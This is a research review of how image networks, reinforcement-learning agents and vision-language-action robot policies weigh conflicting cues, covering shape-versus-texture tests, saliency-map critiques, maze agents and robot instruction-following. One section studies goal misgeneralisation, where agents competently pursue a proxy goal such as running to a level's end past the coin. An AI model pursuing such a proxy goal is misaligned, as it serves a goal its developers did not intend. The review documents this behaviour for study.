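The team started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

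Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and outlines, which remove most of the texture. The networks did much worse than people on these, but they had trained on photographs and may have failed because the drawings were unfamiliar. The team made the conflict images look more like photographs to avoid that problem. When they trained the same network design on pictures with randomly repainted textures, its shape share rose to 81%, which suggests that its preference for texture came largely from its training data.

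For several years, researchers commonly took this result to mean that image networks depend on texture. However, the readability check covered the original photographs, not the blended images. Geirhos and colleagues noted in a footnote that many of the blends seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each blended image. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. People in the original study may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they could not read some of the textures, much as the robot preferred the lamp because it could not read the plan. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, and they still chose the shape much of the time.

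The blends were even harder for networks. When a group of standard networks could answer with any of their usual labels, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters. Restricting the answers to the test's categories raised the shape and texture figures to 20% and 30%, partly by replacing a network's top answer with a lower-ranked one.

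*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), raises further problems with the blends. The added texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. It also carried colour and pieces of outline. Unlike the networks, the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

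Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images. Half show only the outlines of objects with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and half show only shuffled patches of objects with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. Another group of 66 people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each image, a network's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label in its list of answers, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. The network's average score on the shape images measures its sensitivity to shape, and its average on the texture images measures its sensitivity to texture.

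Keeping the two averages separate corrects a fault in the share. When the team reduced the numerical precision of several networks from 32 bits to 2, the share indicated a growing preference for shape even as the networks became less accurate. The separate averages showed that the networks were getting worse at using each cue.

The new images, however, present each cue alone, which is the first condition in the four-condition design, so they cannot show which cue a network follows when both are present. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, but the first figure measures which cue it follows when the two conflict, while the second compares how well it recognizes each cue alone. The shape and texture images also show different objects, which may affect the result. Kim and colleagues support their measure by showing that it responds to various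 training methods as they expected, but this is moderate evidence at best because two of the five groups of methods contained only three networks each.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a suppression test, which weakens one cue in an ordinary image and measures how much accuracy the network keeps. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw the same images and answered by clicking category names instead of icons.

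| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the loss of texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. This contradicts the usual description of these networks as texture-biased, but it doesn't imply that they use global shape. The outline of an ear or a wheel is also a local cue, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the coarse shuffle broke up the whole object.

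Shuffling and smoothing may not do equal damage, which weakens the comparison. By the team's measurements, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal, while the filter left about 52% of the texture signal. These figures measure different properties and aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the treatments were equally severe. The shuffle also creates sharp edges between pieces, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

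Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on a common scale. They first described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, so that the scale would not depend on any of the networks under test. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separated the 16 categories in the undamaged images. Separability, J, is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a treatment is

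SDI = 1 − J(treated) / J(undamaged),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If blurring reduces J from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. A distortion that also scores 0.25 has removed about as much information about the categories, on this scale, and any difference in accuracy between the two should reflect the network more than the treatment.

Jiang and colleagues matched blur and distortion for damage and found that all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 result.

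The reversal may not be due to matching, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both treatments. They replaced the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur and the shuffle with a smooth warping of the image. Before any matching, with each treatment at one fixed setting, blur was already more harmful than warping for four of the five networks. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Blur also weakens edges, so some of the loss attributed to texture may come from shape. Applying the index to the original filter and shuffle would show whether matching or the new treatments caused the reversal.

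The index probably exaggerates how separable the categories were at the start, because the team built the scale from the same 800 undamaged images that served as its baseline, with up to 512 components. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments, networks and images they used.

### Preference and reliance

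The dispute arises partly because the two kinds of test measure different things. A conflict test measures which cue the agent follows when cues disagree, while a suppression test measures how much its ordinary performance depends on a cue. Suppose a robot is right 95% of the time with either the lamp or the plan alone, and always follows the lamp when they conflict. In a conflict test, the lamp's share is 100%. But switching off the lamps barely lowers the robot's accuracy, because it can use the plan, so a suppression test shows almost no reliance on the lamp.

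Both results are correct, and they predict different failures. The robot will cope with a broken bulb but will walk through the wrong door whenever the wrong lamp is on. The conflict result is the one that shows what an agent does when a local cue contradicts a verified record. The suppression result is still useful because it shows whether the agent could have worked from the record alone, and therefore whether the failure counts as overreliance.

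In the four-condition design, comparing agreement trials with single-cue trials shows the effect of removing a cue, and the conflict trials show which cue the agent prefers. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a new image network. The network chose shape more often in conflict images, and its accuracy fell more sharply than a standard network's when the experimenters shuffled the picture. The paper describes the conflict result only as a shift in preference towards shape, not as evidence that the network needs texture less.

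### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

Researchers often use a saliency map instead of running these experiments. The map colours each part of an image by how strongly it appears to affect the network's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, while others blur or cover a region and record how the output changes. A bright patch over the lamp would suggest that the lamp affects the robot's decision, but not that the robot would follow the lamp when it conflicts with the plan.

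Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers for claims that used these maps to explain game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence. The count is seven years old and covers only one branch of the field, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

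Atrey and colleagues' own experiments give a stronger reason for caution about saliency maps. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often marked the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The score is a local cue that an agent could use to track how far a repetitive game has progressed, while the on-screen positions of the player and enemies make up the global state. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the maps looked much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

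The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how much or in what way. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to clear a wall of bricks, a gap in the wall that appeared bright on the map had suggested that the agent aimed at such tunnels. If so, the brightness should have moved with the gap when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways, but it did not. They also expected nearby enemies in Amidar to be brighter than distant ones, but moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness. These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often.

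The weight of a cue is hard to measure partly because changing pixels differs from changing the situation in the game. Blurring a patch may create a picture that the game could never produce, and a network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network behaves in normal play. Moving a brick or an enemy inside the game produces a valid picture in which one known fact has changed.

Saliency maps are more useful when they suggest an experiment. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency for each object in a game and tracked the totals through training. To check how the totals related to behaviour, they gave agents 100 trials in a version of Pong with two balls, only one of which the agent could reach in time. They also swapped the balls' colours to see whether an agent was choosing a ball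 or just a colour. They report that the saliency patterns corresponded to differences in behaviour, a claim the choice trials make testable.

### A checklist for judging a study

- What stands for the global state, and could the agent reach it?
- Could the agent use each cue alone, in the same form as in the conflict trials?
- Does the study give raw counts, including the trials in which the agent followed neither cue?
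- Did the researchers balance sides, colours and positions, and run trials with neither cue?
- If they removed cues, did they show that the removals did comparable damage?
- Does a claim about preference rest on conflicts, and a claim about reliance on removals?
- Which cue was more reliable, judged by what the agent could know at the time?
- If people took part, did they get the same information and the same choice of answers as the agent?
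- If the evidence is a saliency map, did anyone change the situation and check the agent's behaviour?

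## Which cue do reinforcement-learning agents follow in mazes and games?

Mazes and video games work well for conflict tests because researchers can move one object and leave everything else unchanged. In several of the best-known tests, agents followed a cue that someone watching the screen probably would not have suspected.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. For the test, the team put it at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it ran to the end of the level, passing the coin unless it happened to bump into it.

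The coin's location is the global state here because it alone determines where the reward is. The agent could see the coin on the screen as it went past, and a person would notice the coin first, but the agent relied on position and kept going right until the level ended. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the reward did not favour either cue.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts competently outside its training conditions, but it pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, without any claim about its internal workings. The definition requires competence because an agent that gets stuck or dies in the new levels gives little evidence of which cue it follows.

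The team found the same pattern in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

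CoinRun gives another reason to distrust saliency maps. Hilton and colleagues (2020) had studied a CoinRun agent with such tools, and the coin appeared to raise the agent's estimate of its future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the same agent with the coin moved, and it also ran to the end of the level. In one test level, their own agent's estimate rose far more as the agent approached the final wall than when the coin was in view.

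The failure became rarer as more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Levels with the coin away from the end are called distinguishing levels, because the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour there. Minimax regret training, which favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, can find these levels automatically.

### A yellow gem or a red line

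The same team also tested whether agents follow an object's colour or its shape. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went to the gem, following colour over shape. Like the tests with texture and shape images, this one measures a preference.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that objects can disappear from the images the agent receives. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64, which leaves one to four coloured pixels for an object in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If an agent goes to the gem because it can't see the line, its choice doesn't show a preference for colour.

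They therefore built a 5×5 maze in which both shapes stayed visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but when a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line. To a person, red and green are both just colours other than yellow, so the swap should have made little difference.

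The explanation lies in how the network receives images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is at full strength in the red and green grids and absent from the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either red or green. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for colour. If the line is green instead, it and the gem are equally bright in the green grid, so the agent can choose between them by shape.

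To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered each a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour grid explains much, but not all, of the original result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

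Another experiment doesn't fit the explanation. A red line on black is visible in only one grid, and a yellow line looks the same in that grid. Agents trained on the red line should therefore have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, but they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. Their firmest finding is that the seed alone can change which cue an agent follows, even when training is otherwise identical, so a result from a single agent is weak evidence about a training method.

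### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, although the ball itself is on the screen. The paddle is the local cue and the ball's position is the global state. The paddle is also larger than the ball, which may make it easier for a network to use.

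Researchers exposed this by hiding the opponent or altering its movement, which made the agents play worse. Saliency maps did not reveal it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. One version of the game rewrites the console's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that tracked it would have no trouble.

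Delfosse and colleagues made similar changes to other Atari games, such as stopping the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, all ten kinds of agent scored lower than on the original games. The agents whose scores fell least work from a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The team also recruited 128 people, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a variation. These players adapted far better than the agents.

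A lower score alone doesn't show which cue an agent follows, because an agent can also fail when the image is unfamiliar. The Pong result is stronger evidence than the average across games because freezing the opponent breaks one known relationship without changing the ball.

### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Each of these tests compares only a few cues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured agents' choices on a much larger scale and asked whether the agents' training history could predict those choices.

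The agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes, which they saw as 128×128-pixel images. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained with an unrewarded distractor object in some of their mazes, bringing the total to 298.

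For the tests, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Both objects were in the picture and neither was correct, so the results again show preferences.

The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. The predicted probability of choosing object A over object B is

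1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This figure covers the agents trained with distractors as well as the 108 in the main analysis.

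Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents also kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose histories differed in just one feature of the first goal. A feature consistently scored lower when it was missing from that goal.

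When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. The result resembles gradient starvation, and psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If a bell already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that is later paired with the bell.

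### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates an agent's training with a very small model. The real network has 4.8 million parameters. The model has ten numbers, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The table S sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. When the agent faces objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is

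e^(vₐ) / (e^(vₐ) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The simulated training adjusts w in 100 steps. For a stage with one goal and no distractor, each step increases

J = p + τh(p),

where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is 0.5. The second term stops p from going all the way to 1, and training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the agents' choices: the 55 entries of S, τ, and a starting value for w. All 298 agents share them.

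The fitted τ is 0.698, so training raises a goal's value to 1.43, which for a red cross is a rise of 2.82. A blue cross gets 63% of that rise and a red diamond gets 29%, because S gives crosses more weight than red. Their values end at 0.57 and −0.94. When offered both, the simulated agent chooses the blue cross 82% of the time when it reaches either object. After training on a red diamond instead, it chooses a red cross, which matches the goal's colour, over a blue diamond, which matches its shape, 55% of the time.

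The same calculation shows why early preferences persist. After training on a blue diamond, that object has a value of 1.43. Later training on a red cross changes w only in the direction that raises the red cross's value, and the blue diamond's value falls no further than 1.17. When both objects are present, the simulated agent reaches the red cross first in 50% of episodes and the blue diamond first in 38%, although its latest training rewarded only the red cross.

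If the first goal was a red diamond, the red cross starts the second stage at −0.04 because it has already gained value from being red. Training then has to add only 1.47 instead of 2.82, so the cross shape gains about half as much value as it would have from scratch.

The method correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 87.71% of object pairs by one count and 79.03% by another. The lower figure includes only episodes in which the agent reached an object, so it is the better guide to which cue the agent follows. Both counts rank the two objects in a pair the same way, so the gap must come from which pairs they exclude as near-ties.

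Those figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model was about as accurate on training histories held out from fitting. Its error, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed choice rates, was 0.151 on the full data and 0.153 on held-out histories, compared with 0.368 for predicting equal chances for every outcome. A version that left out the first training stage had a clearly higher error, 0.204 on the full data. A version that left out only the order of the stages did almost as well as the original, so order had a small effect on average.

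These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Because seeds mattered so much in the gem-and-line test, their averages over many agents are more trustworthy than their examples of individual agents.

### Why colour won in one study and shape in another

The gem-and-line test seems to contradict Brown and Young, but the two set-ups differ in how easily an agent can use each feature. In the original gem-and-line mazes, an object could shrink to a few pixels, which showed its colour but hardly any of its shape. Brown and Young drew every object in a 16×16-pixel square, large enough to distinguish a cross from a ring.

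Agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simpler maze still preferred the yellow gem when the objects were larger. The colours probably explain much of that remaining preference. Yellow appears in both the red and green colour grids, while red appears only in the red grid, so an agent that had learned to use the green grid could miss the red line. In Brown and Young's mazes, red and blue each use one grid, and no training goal was yellow.

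The gem-and-line result also comes from one pair of objects, whereas the preference for shape is an average over many. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents also preferred colour in some comparisons, as with the red diamond. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape. Nobody has changed these differences one at a time, so it is still unclear how much each contributes.

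### Navigation with and without global coordinates

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that could see nothing, whereas the agents in the tests described above could see everything they needed. The blind agents moved through simulated copies of real buildings and sensed only their own movement. They knew where the goal was relative to their starting point, but not where the walls were.

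In the main experiment, the agents navigated buildings that were new to them, and the coordinates were reset at the start of each episode. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9% (the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, with failures counted as zero). They spent most of their time close to a wall, although training rewarded them for reaching the goal quickly and following walls often lengthens the route.

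Wijmans and colleagues then trained agents with fixed global coordinates, each in a single building. In the building where it was trained, an agent took nearly the shortest route and did not follow walls. Path efficiency averaged 99% over three such buildings. In new buildings, these agents never reached the goal.

In this experiment, the wall is the local cue, and the global state is the building's layout and the agent's place in it. An agent in an unfamiliar building had no direct access to the layout, so following walls was a reasonable strategy, not overreliance. The comparison suggests that agents stop depending on the local cue when reliable global information is available. But the second experiment changed both the coordinates and the number of buildings, so it doesn't show the effect of global coordinates alone. The complete failure in new buildings also shows that a memorized layout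 is useless once the building changes.

The agents in unfamiliar buildings also used more than the latest bump. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. When the team copied an agent's memory into a second agent at the end of a trip, the second agent took shortcuts and skipped the first agent's detours. The first agent had built a partial map from a long series of local cues.

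### When agents use a landmark

A landmark can give an agent global information without coordinates. Liu and Borisyuk (2023) tested this in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated water maze, a task in which a mouse has to find a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water. Their pool was square, with the platform near one corner. The agent could see the colour and distance of the walls ahead, and it earned a reward only for reaching the platform. They trained ten agents in each of seven layouts.

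| Landmarks | Do they show which corner is right? | What trained agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Four wall colours | Yes | Went straight to the platform |
| Two wall colours, asymmetric | Yes | Went straight to the platform |
| Two wall colours, symmetric | They narrow it to two corners | Tried one corner, then the other |
| One wall colour | No | Tried the corners in turn |
| Poster on the east wall | Yes, and it is often in view on the way | Went straight to the platform |
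| Poster on the north or west wall | Yes, but often only after an extra turn | Went straight there, tried corners or circled |

Agents used a landmark when it identified the right corner and stayed in view. If the landmarks could not identify the corner, the best available strategy was to try several. The most informative case is the one with posters on the north and west walls, because the agent could find out where it was but had to take time to turn and look. Many agents went to the nearest corner first, which was right often enough for training to reinforce the guess. Some agents also seem to have found the platform early on by circling and then kept circling.

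Liu and Borisyuk used an image classifier to sort the agents' paths into strategies. The classifier was about 80% accurate on labelled examples and could misclassify lucky guesses as knowledge. In the symmetric layout, half of the paths counted as direct only because the first corner the agent tried happened to be correct.

Liu and Borisyuk's later study, *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), varied how often a landmark signalled a useful choice. The goal lay at the end of a corridor that the agent could always enter by a long route. The only coloured landmark was a pink wall in the middle of the corridor. In some episodes, a gap replaced the wall and gave the agent a shortcut. Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the shortcut would be open.

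All the agents soon learned the long route. Agents trained with the shortcut open in at least 30% of episodes ended up taking it almost every time it was available, while those trained with it open in only 10% took it about half the time. The long route always led to the goal, so an agent that overlooked the shortcut lost only some time, and it had little to gain from changing its route when the shortcut was rarely open.

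Liu and Borisyuk also measured how much each network unit's response differed between when the pink wall was present and when it was absent. Early in training, agents that saw the wall more often kept a stronger response to it. Later, agents that saw it less often but used the shortcut more had the stronger response. This suggests that using a landmark to choose a route strengthens the network's response to it more than seeing it often does. The evidence is only moderate because agents also took different routes when the wall was absent, so part of the measured difference may reflect the route.

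## What do robot policies follow when vision, body position and instructions disagree?

Maze agents usually learn one task from one kind of input. A robot that follows written instructions also uses cameras and joint sensors, and any two of these inputs can point to different actions. A sign held up to the camera can also conflict with them. Researchers have tested all of these conflicts, mostly in simulation, and no single input always determines what the robot does.

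### How a VLA combines its inputs

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of the tests use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, which starts from a network already trained to relate images to text. That network divides each image into patches and represents each patch and each piece of the instruction as a list of numbers called a token. A mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from others, so the word "bottle" can be linked to the patch that shows one.

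A second network, the action expert, reads these tokens and produces a short run of movements. It starts from random numbers, A, and repeats the update

A ← A + δv,

where δ is a small step and v is the network's prediction of how A should change, given the images and the instruction. In the set-up used by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 generates ten movements at a time, and the robot carries out five before it takes new pictures.

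Vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ in how they use proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these readings as 16 numbers for the hand, the gripper and the mobile base. π0.5 rounds each reading to one of 256 levels and adds it to the text of the instruction. Other VLAs turn the readings into separate tokens, and some send these tokens straight to the part of the model that generates movements.

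A policy should rely on different inputs for different questions, so no fixed ranking of them would be right. The instruction determines the goal. If a person asks for the butter, fetching the milk is wrong whatever the camera shows. But the camera is usually much better evidence than the instruction of where the butter is now. Joint sensors measure the arm accurately but give only indirect evidence about the object it is supposed to be holding. VLAs learn which input to use for each question by copying recorded demonstrations, which exposes them to causal confusion.

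### What a score of 95% leaves out

Researchers usually test these policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites of ten. Its test scenes closely match the training scenes, so following the instruction, the layout or the habitual movement takes the robot to the same place. LIBERO therefore includes only the agreement trials of the four-condition design.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed seven things about these tasks: object layout, camera angle, the robot's starting position, wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. Across ten models, success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the change and the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran six VLAs on the altered layouts alone, they still succeeded in 60% to 86% of episodes.

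*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports that the same high-scoring models fail in dim light and carry on as before when the task has changed. The second fault reveals more about what a policy follows. π0.5 did best in these tests, scoring 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

### The scene against the instruction

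In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tests that give a policy a new instruction in a familiar scene. For example, a policy that has only picked up the milk in a scene is asked for the butter, which is also on the table. The targets include objects that were previously in the background and objects absent from the policy's final training. The familiar look of the scene is the local cue. The requested goal and the object's position make up the global state, and the policy receives both.

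| Policy | Usual instruction: success | No instruction: usual task done | New instruction: new task done | New instruction: old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that predicts its movements directly instead of refining them from noise, did its usual task in more than three-quarters of the episodes in which it was told to do a different one. It did the usual task almost as often when given no instruction.

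The exception is the LIBERO-Goal suite, in which ten tasks share one scene. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded there only about 10% of the time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* offers a reason. When the instruction became too degraded to use, the policy it tested did one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the task requested.

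The same study compared this suite with LIBERO-Spatial, where the layout already determines the task, so the instruction is redundant. One of the study's two policies learned to ignore the instruction. The other still used it and failed about two-fifths of its episodes when the instruction and scene conflicted. Policies trained on data without conflicts can therefore weight the same cues very differently, as in the worked example with two features.

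A policy might also fail a new task because it lacks the skill. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the old task's object and repeating one suite with the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, and π0.5 went from 24.4% to 54.4%. The presence of one familiar object therefore caused about 30 points of π0.5's failures on that suite. The other failures may come from lack of skill, so LIBERO-CF scores shouldn't be read as measuring only failure to follow instructions.

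### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues' remedy compares what the policy does with the instruction to what it would do without one. It runs both versions on the same images and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₁ is the movement predicted with the instruction, a₀ is the movement predicted without it, and ω sets the strength. At ω = 1 the result is the ordinary policy.

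Suppose the milk is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the butter is 10 cm to the right. With no instruction, the policy moves the gripper 10 cm left. When asked for the butter, it moves the gripper 4 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right, but the gripper still moves toward the milk. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues chose for π0.5, gives −10 + 1.5 × 6 = −1, or 1 cm left. With ω = 3, their value for OpenVLA-OFT, the result is 8 cm right.

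The simplest version uses the same network for both predictions and needs no further training. On LIBERO-CF, it raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second version gets a₀ from a separate copy trained without instructions, which raised the two rates to 46.3% and 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed close to zero, at 2.1% even with the trained copy.

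Guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. Without extra training, π0.5's completions of the old task fell by 17.4 points, nearly five times the gain in correct completions. Judging from the arithmetic, one reason may be that the gripper can end up between two objects and pick up neither. Fang and colleagues also found that too large an ω made the movements less accurate, and they note that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

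They then tested the trained version on a real arm, with ten trials per instruction. π0.5 had learned one task per scene from 20 demonstrations and most of the alternatives from a single demonstration each. Guidance raised contact with the right target by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average.

On four of the alternative tasks, adding a second demonstration per task helped π0.5 slightly more than adding guidance, and doing both worked best. The policy succeeded in 8 of 40 trials after one demonstration per task and in 22 of 40 after two. Guidance raised these counts to 20 and 30. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to look at training-time remedies such as CofactVLA, LangForce and GuidedVLA as well.

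Zhang and colleagues retested the version without extra training. It again raised π0.5's success on three of the LIBERO-CF suites, from 12.3% to 17.9%, but success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Fang and colleagues had reported no such loss on familiar tasks with the real arm, where they used the separately trained copy. Anyone using the version without extra training should measure how much it lowers success on everyday tasks, which will usually be most of the robot's work.

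### When the instruction is the shortcut

One row of the table doesn't fit the idea that vision simply overrides language. π0 did the usual task 18.5% of the time with no instruction, but 45% of the time when told to do something else. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests use different mixes of tasks and an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar. Still, if the scene alone drove π0 to do the usual task, an instruction to do something else should not have made it do that task more often.

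Zhang and colleagues separated the two influences in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes. Here, the remembered place is the local cue, and the object's current position, which the cameras show, is the global state.

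In the other test, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller policies, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, went to the place used in that scene's original task, so the scene determined their movement. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had been in its own training scene. These three responded to the object's name as if it named a location. Someone watching any of the six would see an arm reach for the wrong object and would need the results of both tests to know why.

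This need not contradict Fang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 often repeats the task it was trained on in a scene. Many LIBERO-CF targets appeared only in the background during training, so π0.5 may not have learned to link their names to any location.

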